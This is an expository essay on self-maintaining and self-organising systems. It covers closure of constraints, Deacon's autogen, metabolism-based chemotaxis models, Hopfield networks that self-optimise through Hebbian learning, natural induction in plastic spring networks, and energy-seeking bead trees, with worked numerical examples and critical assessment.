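Di Paolo's adaptivity closely resembles Ashby's ultrastability, in which critical states trigger a change before the animal reaches its fatal limits. But Ashby chose the homeostat's limits, and the machine stayed intact when its magnets went beyond them. For Di Paolo, the limit is the point at which the system stops producing itself, and the system also produces the parts that respond to the danger.

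Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the metabolism. A regulator that rose and fell with the metabolism would be weakest when the cell most needed it. Simulations can help determine whether a cell can do without such a subsystem.

### Work and constraints

Autopoiesis also left unclear what kind of circle of causes makes a system self-producing. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain on the hills and runs back to the sea, but few people would say that the water cycle pursues a goal. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that a circle of causes is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have its own purposes. If outside conditions such as sunlight and the slope of the hills are enough to determine what happens, the circle is just a chain of changes that leads back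 to its start.

Stuart Kauffman suggested what else is needed, starting from the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as the constrained release of energy. If gunpowder burns in the open, its energy spreads in all directions, mostly as heat. In a cannon, the barrel lets the gas expand in only one direction, so the gas does work on the ball. But making the barrel also took work, and firing the cannon does not make another barrel.

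In a cell, the work does build the constraints. A bacterium that lives on sugar and oxygen uses energy from its food to pump protons, which are hydrogen atoms without their electrons, out through its membrane. Most of them can get back in only through a protein that acts as a turbine, using their flow to make ATP. This molecule powers most of the cell's activities, including making more membrane and more turbines. If the membrane leaked, protons would flow back through the leaks without making ATP, and their energy would be lost as heat. Kauffman called this a work–constraint cycle.

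### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, made the idea more exact by defining a constraint relative to a particular process and a particular length of time. Something is a constraint on a process if it affects the process but is not changed by it over that time. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and is intact at the end of it. Over a longer period the enzyme wears out, and it then counts as something that another process has to produce.

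A set of constraints forms a closure when each one depends on another in the set to maintain it and helps to maintain another in turn. An inclined plane constrains a sliding block, but the sliding does nothing to maintain the plane, so there is no closure.

Three constraints in a simplified bacterium, with round numbers, show how this works.

| Constraint | What it does | Time for one event | Average lifetime | What its upkeep depends on |
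|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | Turn food into membrane material | 0.01 seconds | 10 hours | Ribosomes |
| Membrane | Stops amino acids from drifting away | 0.01 seconds | 20 hours | Enzymes |
| Ribosomes | Assemble enzymes from amino acids | 20 seconds | 40 hours | Membrane, which keeps their raw materials in the cell |

In the 20 seconds that a ribosome takes to assemble an enzyme, only about one ribosome in 7,200 breaks down. The ribosomes are therefore effectively constant while they work, as the definition requires. Over days they are not constant, and the bacterium needs its membrane to make new ribosomes. The membrane depends on the enzymes, which depend on the ribosomes.

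If a drug stops the ribosomes, the other parts fail too, but at different speeds. Let e be the amount of enzyme and m the amount of membrane, both as fractions of their normal values. With no new enzymes, e falls as e′ = −e/10, with time in hours. The membrane still receives new material in proportion to the remaining enzymes, so m′ = (e − m)/20. After 20 hours, 14 per cent of the enzymes and 60 per cent of the membrane are left, and after 60 hours, about 0.2 per cent and 10 per cent. The membrane fails because it loses the enzymes, the constraint that maintained it, even though the drug does not act on the membrane directly.

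A system with closure still depends on its surroundings. The bacterium needs food, and heat or poison can destroy it. Only the dependence among an organism's constraints is closed, and Montévil and Mossio stress that organisms are open to flows of energy and matter in the same way as other physical systems.

### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed the autogen, a system much simpler than the bacterium in the example, to show how such mutual dependence could begin. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes how the autogen combines two processes, each of which would end itself if it ran alone.

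One is reciprocal catalysis, in which molecules speed up one another's production. If X helps to make Y and Y helps to make X, both multiply quickly, but they soon use up the raw materials around them and drift apart. The other is self-assembly, in which molecules fit together into a shell, like the protein coat of a virus. Self-assembly stops when the loose shell molecules nearby run out.

In the autogen, catalysis also produces the shell molecules. Shells therefore form fastest where catalysis is fastest, and tend to enclose some of the catalysts. A closed shell keeps the catalysts together but cuts them off from new raw materials, so catalysis stops. If a knock breaks the shell where raw materials are plentiful, catalysis restarts and makes more catalysts and shell molecules until a new shell closes. If the contents have spread, two shells may close instead of one, in which case the autogen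 has reproduced.

Catalysis makes new shell molecules, and the shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart, so each process depends on the other. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this mutual dependence is a constraint that belongs to neither process alone and survives repeated damage and repair. An autogen can succeed or fail at persisting, and they say that it produces this standard of success itself, unlike a machine, whose standard comes from its designer.

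A closed autogen, like the dried tardigrade, would be an exception to Jonas's claim that an organism must stay active to exist. But the autogen is a theoretical model, and describing a possible chemistry does not show that life began with it.

### How a cell differs from a whirlpool

Whirlpools and cells both keep their form while matter passes through them, but a cell also makes the structures that shape it. Its membrane, enzymes and ribosomes are products of the chemistry they shape, and they fall apart if that chemistry stops for long enough. The walls and plughole of a bath shape the whirlpool in it, but the whirlpool doesn't make them, and they are unchanged when the water runs out and the whirlpool disappears.

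According to Mossio and Bich, people disagree about whether dissipative structures such as whirlpools constrain themselves. One could say that a whirlpool's pattern of flow constrains the water, and that the water's motion maintains the pattern. But even if that is right, the whirlpool has only one constraint of its own, while a cell has many different ones that maintain each other.

Hamidi and Deacon call convection cells and candle flames "self-eliminating" because their activity uses up the difference that drives it. They add that such structures use it up as fast as possible, which is too strong as a general rule. Still, neither a convection cell nor a flame has anything like the autogen's shell, which stops the reactions by closing while the catalysts are still together.

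A candle flame is a harder case than a whirlpool. It melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air by heating the air above it, so it helps to maintain the conditions it needs. But a person made the wick, and the flame slowly destroys it.

### Swimming without a sensor

Self-maintenance alone does not explain how a bacterium swims towards food. In 1969, the biologist Julius Adler seemed to show that this behaviour, chemotaxis, does not depend on the cell's metabolism. *Escherichia coli* swam towards some chemicals it could not use and ignored some it could. Biologists concluded that receptors on the cell's surface detect certain chemicals and control its swimming, whatever state the cell is in. Later experiments on another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, suggested that its chemotaxis does depend on metabolism. When researchers stopped it from metabolising an attractant, it stopped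 swimming towards that attractant but still swam towards others.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria with no receptors. Each contained a catalyst that decayed but also used an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself. The bacteria either ran in a straight line or tumbled, turning on the spot to face a random direction. The probability of tumbling was proportional to the amount of catalyst, so a well-fed bacterium tumbled so often that it hardly moved, while a starving one wandered.

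The researchers placed 100 of these bacteria evenly in a square 200 units wide, with both resources most concentrated at one point. The bacteria gathered near that point, although none could detect its direction. They found it by wandering, and stayed because their metabolism worked well there.

Other experiments changed what the bacteria could use:

- A second pair of resources, spread evenly at half the first pair's peak concentration, kept the bacteria tumbling wherever they were, so they no longer gathered at the first source.
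- With a different pair of resources in each of two corners, the bacteria gathered in both. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that blocked the metabolism of one pair, and the bacteria left that corner but stayed in the other.
- In a uniform supply of food, the bacteria moved away from an area that contained a metabolic poison.
- When one ingredient was available only in a strip on the left, food on the right attracted only those bacteria that had already picked up the missing ingredient.

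In the last experiment, one resource increased in one direction and the other at right angles to it, with a poison in between. After 50 trials, most of the 5,000 simulated bacteria were where the combined effect of the two resources and the poison let their metabolism work well, not where either resource was most concentrated. A receptor for a single chemical could not have led them there. The bacteria could also avoid a poison that neither they nor their ancestors had met, as long as it slowed their metabolism.

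The result demonstrates well that the state of a metabolism can guide movement, but it is weaker evidence that self-production matters. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reaction, whose catalyst did not help to make itself, would have produced much of the same behaviour. They also chose the direction of the link from catalyst to tumbling. If they had reversed it, well-fed bacteria would have moved away from food and starving ones would have stayed put. Ashby's gas thermostat has the same problem, since reversing one link turns regulation into runaway change. Self-production alone does not determine which way such a link should work, though natural selection could eliminate bacteria with the wrong one.

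The model also makes it easy for the bacteria to survive, because swimming takes no energy and they never use up the food around them. A bacterium that responds only to its metabolism cannot react to a poison until the poison has begun to harm it. In later simulations, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found some situations in which simple behaviour based only on the metabolism did not prolong survival, and some in which simple behaviour based only on the surroundings failed. A basic switch between the two was enough to combine them. This gives some support to Barandiaran and Moreno, because the combination includes a sensor that does not depend on the present state of the metabolism.

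### Does self-maintenance create norms?

Even if a cell produces the constraints that keep it going, it does not obviously follow that stopping would be a failure. Physicists can describe a fire going out or a cell dying without calling either one bad. Critics conclude that the idea of success comes from the observer, as Maturana and Varela originally thought.

Mossio and Bich reply by identifying the goal of an organism with the conditions of its own existence. A knife goes on existing whether or not it cuts well, but the heart's beating helps to maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. What the heart must do therefore depends on how the body works, not on anyone's opinion. By this standard, a heart can be working badly before it stops.

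This works as an account of function, but the norm is conditional. It specifies what a heart must do for the body to continue, without establishing that it would be good for the body to continue. The bacteria in an infected wound meet the same standard as the patient. A stronger kind of value needs a further argument, such as Jonas's appeal to our own experience of being alive.

The standard also depends on how a system works now, rather than on its history as in Wright's account. Two identical cells therefore have the same purposes however they arose. Mossio and Bich add that natural selection cannot be the ultimate source of purpose, because it acts on organisms that can already keep themselves alive.

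Hamidi and Deacon extend this into an argument about where goals come from. In artificial intelligence, an engineer supplies the reward that a learning system pursues. Theories such as Keramati and Gutkin's derive reward from the body's set points and explain the set points by evolution. But evolution requires things that survive and reproduce, so it cannot explain how the first such things arose. Hamidi and Deacon think this chain of explanations ends with a physical system that maintains and reproduces itself.

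The chain of explanation could plausibly end with a self-maintaining system, though the earlier links are still needed. Such a system might explain why there are any goals at all, but not why the human body settles near 37 °C, which evolution still explains best.

López-Díaz and Gershenson make a different objection, that theories of this kind can treat agency as something that simply appears once a system is alive. They prefer to separate several conditions and test for each. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints it depends on, and goal-directed if its activity favours staying within the limits of survival. It is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what might happen next. By that standard, Egbert's simulated bacteria are not agents, because they respond only to the present state of their metabolism.

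### Acting against survival

If an organism's basic goal is to maintain itself, some ordinary biological events look like failures. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, Pacific salmon die after they spawn, and cells in a tadpole's tail destroy themselves as the tadpole turns into a frog.

Jonas had already denied that survival alone was the point. He argued that if permanence were all that mattered, life need never have started, since a rock lasts longer. "Not duration as such, but 'duration of what?' is the question", he wrote in a passage that Weber and Varela quote. This explains why an organism can change a great deal to go on living its kind of life, but it does not explain the case of the bee, whose life ends.

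Another reply is to look at a larger system. The tail cells belong to a frog, which needs to lose its tail, and the bee belongs to a colony. Mossio and Bich allow that some systems larger than an organism, such as symbioses and ecosystems, might also form a closure. This reply is convincing for the tail cells, because the animal that benefits is the one that made them. It is reasonable for the bee if the colony maintains the constraints it depends on. But the reply would explain nothing if one could always choose a larger system to fit the case. It is harder to apply to the salmon, whose offspring are separate animals that do nothing to maintain their parents.

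Hamidi and Deacon avoid this problem by making reproduction part of the basic goal, so that an organism needs to survive only long enough to reproduce, as the salmon does. But natural selection already explained the salmon, and the change moves the theory closer to the evolutionary account it was meant to underlie.

Neither reply covers a person on hunger strike. The striker's body made the brain that formed the plan, and the striker can pursue it only while alive, but the plan does not serve the body. The most defensible conclusion is that self-maintenance makes it possible for an organism to have goals, but not every goal has to serve self-maintenance.

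### Particular goals

Grass and grasshoppers both survive, but in completely different ways, so the goal of surviving cannot explain why one grows towards light and the other jumps. Hamidi and Deacon accept this and treat survival as a threshold that many ways of life can meet, with no single scale for ranking them. Goals such as finding food or keeping water and salts in balance are then means of staying above it.

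They also argue that a goal of this kind can differ from maximising a reward. Suppose that foraging in the open brings an animal 10 units of food a day with a 20 per cent risk of attack, and hiding brings no food and no risk. If its average risk must not exceed 10 per cent, it gets the most food by foraging on half the days, for an average of 5 units a day. Suppose instead that the animal maximises a reward equal to its food minus a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk. It should then forage every day if the penalty is below 0.5 and never forage if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture is equally good, including foraging every day, which exceeds the risk limit. No penalty makes foraging on half the days the only best choice.

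The example shows that limits can produce different behaviour from rewards, but experiments would have to test whether animals follow a limit on their average risk. It also assumes that the animal looks for food in the open and knows the risk.

Egbert's bacteria are the most direct answer to the objection, because what attracts them depends on what their metabolism can use at that moment. This works for needs that the metabolism registers directly, but not for the cat at the mousehole. An empty stomach may explain why the cat is looking for food, but a well-fed cat will also watch a mousehole, and nothing in its metabolism indicates which hole the mouse used yesterday. The cat can only know that if experience has changed its nervous system.

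## 1982 to now: networks of parts that learn to settle better

A cat that goes back to the hole a mouse used yesterday has some trace of that event in its nervous system. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that such traces lie in the connections between nerve cells, and that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. This change depends only on those two cells, and neither has to represent a mouse or a hole. Since the 1980s, researchers have found that networks with connections of this kind can restore a whole pattern from part of it. Under some conditions, the networks also get better at solving problems that no part of them represents.

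### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network of simple units, each of which is either on or off. The arithmetic is easiest if on is +1 and off is −1. The link between units i and j has a strength wᵢⱼ, which is positive if it pushes the two units to match and negative if it pushes them to differ. Each unit adds up what it receives from the others:

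hᵢ = wᵢ₁s₁ + wᵢ₂s₂ + wᵢ₃s₃ + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states of the other units. The unit then switches to +1 if hᵢ is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The units update one at a time, in random order.

To store a pattern, one sets the link between every two units to +1 if they match in the pattern and to −1 if they differ. To store several patterns, one adds up the values that each pattern gives for each link. Hebb's rule would produce the same links if the network spent some time in each pattern.

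Hopfield assigned an energy to each state of the network. It measures conflict and need not be physical energy:

E = −(the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units)

Suppose four units store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. In that state all six links agree with the units they join, so the energy is −6. If the first unit flips to −1, its three links conflict with the state while the other three still agree, so the energy rises to 0. The first unit now receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it returns to +1 when it next updates, and the energy falls back to −6. Each of the other units has one link in conflict and two that agree, so none of them changes even if it updates first.

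The energy can never rise. When unit i changes by an amount Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −Δsᵢhᵢ. A unit changes only in the direction of its input, so Δsᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. In the example, Δs₁ is 2 and h₁ is 3, which gives the drop of 6. Four units have only 16 possible states, so the energy cannot keep falling and the network must come to rest.

The network can also come to rest in the mirror image of the stored pattern, −1, −1, +1, +1, which also has an energy of −6. If two of the four units flip, the energy is 2, and the network can end in either state depending on which unit updates first.

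The proof also requires each link to be equally strong in both directions. If one unit copies a second while the second does the opposite of the first, the two keep cycling through the same states. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random links that didn't meet this condition. They usually came to rest anyway, but sometimes they cycled or wandered among a few similar states.

In another simulation, Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units. From random starting states, the network ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image about 85 per cent of the time, and in a stable state with no obvious meaning about 10 per cent of the time. Recall became poor when the number of patterns exceeded about 15 per cent of the number of units.

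### A dinner at two tables

In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank used the links for another purpose, to represent the constraints of a problem. Suppose guests at a dinner have to choose between two tables. A positive link joins two guests who get on, a negative link joins two who quarrel, and the energy measures how badly the seating suits the guests as a whole. Guests move, one at a time, whenever this reduces their own conflict. They stop when nobody can do better by moving alone, often in an arrangement well short of the best. This is only what Ashby called selection by equilibrium, and repeating it would not make the guests any better at finding a good arrangement.

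Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, let the links change slowly. The network starts in a random state and settles, and each link then shifts slightly according to Hebb's rule. A disturbance puts the units in a new random state, and the process repeats many times. At the dinner, guests who end up at the same table would get on slightly better afterwards, and guests at different tables slightly worse. The seating is still judged by how well they got on originally.

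This makes each visited state easier to reach again, and it can also make the network reach better states that it has never visited.

For example, suppose 15 guests belong to five families of three. Links within a family have a strength of 1 and links between families have a strength of 0.1. The best arrangement has everyone at one table, with an energy of −24. If one family sits at a second table, the energy is −16.8, but nobody moves. Each member of that family feels a total pull of 2 from the two relatives at the same table and 1.2 from the 12 guests at the other.

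Now suppose that a different family sits apart at each of five dinners, and that the whole group has never sat together. Any two families share a table at three of the five dinners. If each dinner strengthens a link by 0.01 when two guests share a table and weakens it by 0.01 when they don't, a link between families gains 0.03 and loses 0.02 over the five dinners, while a link within a family gains 0.05. After 41 rounds of five dinners, links between families have a strength of 0.51 and links within families 3.05. Each member of the family sitting apart now feels a total pull of 6.12 from the 12 other guests and 6.10 from their two relatives. One member therefore changes tables, the other two follow, and everyone sits together for the first time.

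This works because the links record pairs of guests, not whole arrangements. Each dinner gets one family wrong but most pairs right, and the errors differ between dinners, so they partly cancel out.

This learning works only if the network visits states that are better than average. Suppose the usual arrangements were worse, with two families always sitting apart from the other three and each possible pair of families taking its turn. Any two families would then share a table at four dinners out of ten, so the links between families would weaken and the best arrangement would become harder to reach.

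Watson, Mills and colleagues explain in *Individual and Global Adaptation in Networks* why it usually does. In a network of 100 units, a change in one unit affects only 99 of the 4,950 links. Each step can therefore change the energy only a little, so a state with very low energy tends to have long slopes leading down to it. Low-energy states have larger basins on average, so the network reaches them more often, and their basins then grow further.

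The same positive feedback can lock the network into a poor state if the links change too fast. If each dinner shifted the links by 1 instead of 0.01, a single dinner with one family apart would change that family's links with the others from 0.1 to −0.9. The guests would then keep returning to that split.

Units can follow Hebb's rule without anyone imposing it. Watson and colleagues point out that if a unit changes its links to reduce its own conflict in the present state, it strengthens links with units that match it and weakens links with units that differ, as the rule requires. In *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, Watson, Mills and Buckley therefore describe the parts as self-interested.

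But this selfishness is mild because the links are equal in both directions. When a guest moves and reduces their own conflict, the total conflict of the other guests falls by the same amount, so the equations exclude cases where one gains at the others' overall expense, such as a fox catching a rabbit.

The effect also occurs in networks whose units vary continuously instead of being simply on or off. Zarco and Froese (2018) studied these networks in *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*.

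### Springs that give way

Through natural selection, brains evolved connections that change with use, and in a computer model a programmer supplies the rule for changing them. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, asked whether the same improvement could occur in a physical system that neither selection nor a designer had set up to learn. They simulated weights joined by springs that, like all real springs, are slightly plastic.

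A spring with natural length l that is stretched or squeezed to length r stores an energy of ½k(r − l)², where k is its stiffness. The weights quickly move to where the total energy cannot fall any further nearby. Some springs are still under tension there, because the positions that would relax one spring would strain another. Each spring then slowly gives way:

l′ = (k/γ)(r − l)

The constant γ is large, so the natural length l changes slowly. If a spring has a natural length of 10 but its neighbours hold it at 12, its natural length drifts towards 12. This change reduces the spring's tension and plays the same role as Hebb's rule in the earlier networks.

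A first simulation used 15 weights, which settled within about 10 seconds, while the springs deformed over about 100 seconds. Before the springs changed, random starting positions led to many different arrangements. Afterwards, more than 98 per cent led to the arrangement in which the weights had been resting. The springs had formed a memory of that arrangement, although it was no better than the others.

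To get an improvement, Buckley and colleagues added occasional shocks that moved the weights to random positions without altering the springs. The weights must settle much faster than the shocks arrive, and the springs must change so slowly that many shocks pass before they differ much. If shocks come too often, the weights are rarely in a good arrangement, but if they are too rare, the springs adapt to the first arrangement, as they did in the simulation with 15 weights.

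The researchers then tested whether a network of 300 weights could learn to solve a problem.

The first test was to find an arrangement with low energy under the original springs. Because those springs had changed, the researchers transferred each arrangement to a copy of the original network, let it settle there, and measured its energy. As the shocks continued, the energies fell below any that the original network had reached from the same starting positions. In eight of ten runs, the best result was more than 3 standard deviations below the original average, and the median distance was 3.4.

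In the second test, perfectly elastic springs defined the problem, and weaker plastic springs, which joined almost every pair of weights, did the learning. After the last shock, the plastic springs had time to relax completely, so only the elastic springs still exerted any force. Eight of ten runs again ended more than 3 standard deviations from the average. In a version where each weight had only two possible positions, eight of ten runs ended more than 4 standard deviations from it. This version is equivalent to MaxCut, the standard hard problem in computer science of dividing a network into two parts so that the links between them have the greatest total weight.

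If the energies followed a bell curve, a result 3.4 standard deviations below average would turn up about once in 3,000 attempts. Someone could therefore do about as well by letting the original network settle several thousand times and keeping the best arrangement. But that requires a memory for past results and a way to compare them, whereas the springs improve without comparing anything. The springs also make use of mediocre results, while Ashby's homeostat discards every arrangement that fails, which is one reason its search can take so long.

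The tests compare the plastic network only with simple settling, not with the best search methods. The test problems also suit the network unusually well, because both the problems and the springs consist of pairwise relations. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct problems that such a network cannot solve. If a good solution depended on particular combinations of three or more weights, the pairwise information recorded in the springs could be useless.

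### Is low energy a goal?

After learning, the network reaches nearly the same arrangement from any starting point and returns to it after every shock, so it shows more plasticity and persistence than before. Low energy also explains why it tends to end in one arrangement rather than another.

But in the first test, the final network no longer contains the problem it solved. Its springs have adapted to whatever arrangements they were in, good or bad, and only someone with a copy of the original springs can tell that the result is an improvement. In the second test, the problem springs are still there, but the researchers chose them. In both tests, the weights and springs would last just as long in a poor arrangement as in a good one, and like the marble in its bowl, they need no energy to stay in a good one.

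Low energy could matter to an organism if the links stood for something it needed, such as amounts of different enzymes that work well together. Natural induction might then help meet the need, but it would not explain why the organism has that need.

### Induction and natural selection

Buckley and colleagues conclude that natural selection is not the only source of adaptation in nature. Their conclusion depends on defining adaptation as a process that solves problems better than simple downhill movement and improves with experience. They deliberately leave survival and reproduction out of the definition, so a biologist who considers these essential to adaptation could accept every simulation result and still reject the conclusion.

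Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, extend the claim to evolution. They argue that networks of genes, chemical reactions and species can meet the basic conditions, because these networks are occasionally disturbed and their connections give way under stress. They suggest that natural selection may sometimes preserve adaptations that natural induction produced.

For example, suppose that drought repeatedly disturbs a plant's chemistry, and that its reactions gradually come to settle in a state that uses less water. Plants whose genes help them reach this state more reliably would leave more offspring, and after many generations seedlings might reach it without any drought. The state would have first arisen from the way the plant's reactions settled, and selection would then have made it heritable.

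The proposal is plausible but needs evidence from organisms. An experiment would have to show that a living network settles into better states after repeated disturbances, and that changes in its connections, not selection among cells or organisms, cause the improvement. Even then, selection might explain why the connections change in a useful way. Buckley and colleagues do not claim that the right conditions are common.

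### From a cell's energy to a striped tissue

Researchers use Hopfield's mathematics to study cells as well as nerves. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews models of how cells take on different types and how molecules assemble themselves. A related question is how cells that only keep themselves alive could build and repair a body.

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, simulated a sheet of cells that had to form three stripes like those of the French flag. A cell was red if it contained up to 5 units of a signalling molecule, white if it contained 5 to 10, and blue if it contained more than 10. All the cells began blue. They could pass the molecule to their neighbours through adjustable channels, along with a second molecule that the researchers called "stress"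 and a third that reduced the stress.

Each cell also needed energy to survive. It started with 70 units and lost 0.8 at every step, so without more it would die after about 88 steps. It received more energy the closer its stripe was to the correct pattern. Every cell in a tissue had the same small artificial neural network, which controlled its channels and signals. Simulated evolution selected these networks over 250 generations according to how many cells had the right colour within 100 steps.

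In 20 runs, the tissue the researchers studied most closely averaged 94.4 per cent of the correct pattern. In one run, they turned two columns of red cells white at step 110, and the tissue restored the red stripe in 10 steps, though a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue died. Over 1,000 steps, ten times the length used during selection, the tissue averaged 87.7 per cent, with large differences between runs.

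Stress mattered less than the main experiments suggested. When the researchers held it at zero, the same tissue reached only 67.3 per cent and the red stripe died. But they had chosen this tissue because it used stress in a lifelike way. It was the only one of ten successful, separately evolved tissues that needed stress to survive, and three of the others did better without it.

The simulated tissue sometimes changed suddenly long after it had settled, so the researchers watched flatworms for longer than usual. They cut up the worms and used a drug to make pieces regenerate without heads. Of 181 headless worms, 22 per cent started to change shape again after four weeks or more, and most of those grew a normal head. This was a discovery about flatworms, but it is weak support for the model. The simulated tissue drifted away from a nearly correct pattern and then returned, whereas these worms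 had kept an abnormal shape for weeks. The experiment also did not test whether stress caused the change.

The flag came from the researchers, who built it into both the energy supply and the score used to select which networks survived. Each cell also received a number giving the difference between the size of its patch of colour and the size of a complete stripe. The cells were therefore not components in the strict sense, because each had some information about what the whole was supposed to achieve.

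Evolution gave the cells a way to reach the pattern by exchanging signals. It did not select directly for repair or long-term stability, so both were by-products, though they are less surprising because the cells kept receiving energy for the correct pattern. The simulation shows that a cell's need for energy can drive the upkeep of a much larger pattern if the cell's energy supply depends on that pattern. In a real embryo, natural selection would have to produce that dependence.

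### Microbes as an electrical circuit

Natural selection acts mainly on the members of an ecosystem, not on the ecosystem as a whole. *Ecosystems as adaptive living circuits* (Dhanuka, Flamholz and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the flow of energy through a community of microbes.

Microbes get energy by moving electrons from one chemical to another. Dhanuka and colleagues therefore treat the community as an electrical circuit, in which the junctions are the chemicals that can hold an electron and each link is a species that moves electrons between two of them. The more abundant the species, the better its link conducts. Species that capture light act as batteries. The abundance Λ of each species follows a local rule:

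Λ′ = σ − mΛ

Here σ is the rate at which electrons release energy on that link, and m is the energy each unit of the species needs for upkeep. A species grows if it releases more energy than it needs, and otherwise declines.

In simulations with ten chemicals and 45 species, the circuit died out when the battery had a strength of 1, but reached a lasting state at a strength of 3. The threshold was about 2. An ordinary circuit carries some current however weak its battery is, but here the links themselves disappear if they release too little energy. The threshold μ depends on upkeep as follows:

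(e^μ − 1)μ = m/χ

The number χ depends on the chemistry. At a threshold of 2, the left side is about 12.8. Doubling the upkeep doubles the left side to about 25.6, which raises the threshold only to about 2.44.

Above the threshold, a species that had almost died out usually recovered. One link that started nearly a thousand times weaker than the strongest ended up about as strong as the others. Two ordinary links in series show roughly why. If their conductances are 1 and 9 and the total voltage is 10 volts, the voltage is 9 volts across the weak link and 1 volt across the strong one. The energy released per unit of conductance is the voltage squared, which is 81 for the weak link and 1 for the strong one. Under a growth rule like the one above, the weak link would gain on the strong one until they were more equal.

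Some living networks, such as slime moulds, prune their weak links instead of keeping them. Dhanuka and colleagues attribute the difference to selection, which acts on the slime mould as a whole and can favour a rule that spares it from maintaining veins that carry little. In an ecosystem, no single organism has to maintain the idle species.

Although each species responded only to its own energy, the circuits released nearly as much total energy as their chemistry allowed. In the ten-chemical circuits, the final total was about seven times closer to the maximum than chance would predict. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the ecosystem was trying to maximise its energy use.

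But the growth rule contains no such aim. For simple loops, Dhanuka and colleagues showed that growth pushes each species in roughly the direction that raises the total, while upkeep prevents the circuit from reaching the exact maximum. The modellers chose both the rule and the set of possible species, and evolution does not change the rule during a simulation. The result comes from simulated circuits, mostly with random reaction rates, not from measurements of a living community such as a sealed column of pond mud in sunlight.

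## 2013 to now: driven matter that appears to seek energy

The microbial circuits released nearly as much energy as they could, although no species in them responded to the total released. A lifeless dish of metal beads in oil can also begin to draw more energy.

In *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) placed 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, in thick oil in a dish 15 centimetres wide, inside a grounded metal ring. They applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts between the ring and an electrode about 4 centimetres above the oil. The current was only 25 to 100 microamps, so the oil hardly warmed up.

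The voltage separates positive and negative charge within each bead, so the beads attract one another. It also stirs the oil. Beads that start in the middle of the dish gather into strings. When one string reaches the ring, it becomes the trunk of a tree with swaying branches, and the current jumps. At about 26,000 volts, repeated trials produced trees of very different shapes that all drew almost the same current.

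Kondepudi and colleagues describe the tree by its entropy production, which is the voltage V times the current I, divided by the absolute temperature T:

Σ = VI/T

At 26,000 volts and 50 microamps, the power is 1.3 watts. Dividing this by the temperature, 295 kelvin (22 °C), gives an entropy production of about 4.4 milliwatts per kelvin. The voltage and temperature stay almost constant during a trial, so higher entropy production here means more current. The researchers acknowledge that they could have used the current instead, and say they chose entropy production because it applies to other systems too.

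The base of the tree can slide along the ring. The researchers moved the electrode off centre and used two plastic gates to keep the base of a branchless tree where it drew little current. The tree moved back and forth between the gates, and when they opened one, it moved to a place where it drew more current. In another trial, tilting the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds knocked the tree out of its usual place, but it returned once the dish was level. When the researchers coated part of the ring with a highly resistive material, the tree moved up to the edge of the coating and then backed away.

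The tree also repairs itself. If someone breaks off a branch, the loose beads rejoin the tree, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current returns to its earlier value. The researchers also arranged 20 beads as ten trees of two, five trees of four, and so on up to a single tree of 20. Longer trees drew more current. When the researchers repeatedly tilted the dish, short trees tended to join into longer ones, and long trees were more likely than short ones to return to their original length.

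The tree therefore shows plasticity and persistence, the two signs of goal-directed behaviour that Babcock and McShea describe. Kondepudi and colleagues called its behaviour "energy-seeking" and said that no theory yet explained it.

### What moves the tree

Four years later, the same group proposed a mechanism for part of this behaviour. In *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used gates to hold the base of a tree in place, and the rest swung from side to side, in some trials for eight hours. This was puzzling if the tree was seeking current, because the tip kept moving away from the electrode even though the current was highest when the tip was closest to it.

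Their explanation is that charge from the electrode collects on the surface of the oil and attracts the tip of the tree. The tree carries nearby charge away to the ring, so charge soon runs low around the tip, which then moves towards places that have more. In their model, the charge y at each point changes like this:

y′ = σ(M − y) − cy/(d² + s)

Here M is the most charge the point can hold, d is the point's distance from the tip, and σ, c and s are constants. If all three constants are 1 and the tip stays still, the charge settles at 50 per cent of M directly under the tip and at 91 per cent of M three units away. There is then more charge on either side of the tip than beneath it, and a small movement to one side can start the tip swinging. Above a certain level of charge, the model tip cannot stay at rest and goes into a lasting cycle, as the Brusselator does.

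The model also predicts that if the tree is held still, charge will build up elsewhere, so the tree will move unusually fast when released. The researchers used a magnet to hold the tree near one end of its swing for about 100 seconds. In six of seven trials, the tree's first swing after release was faster than usual.

In another experiment, the tree drew more current when it swung freely than when a magnet held it close to the electrode. After the researchers subtracted an estimate of the current that bypassed the tree, the difference was about 44 per cent. That percentage depends heavily on the estimate, because most of the current bypasses the tree. In an earlier test, adding a tree to an empty dish raised the current by about 2 per cent, from 10.5 to about 10.7 microamps.

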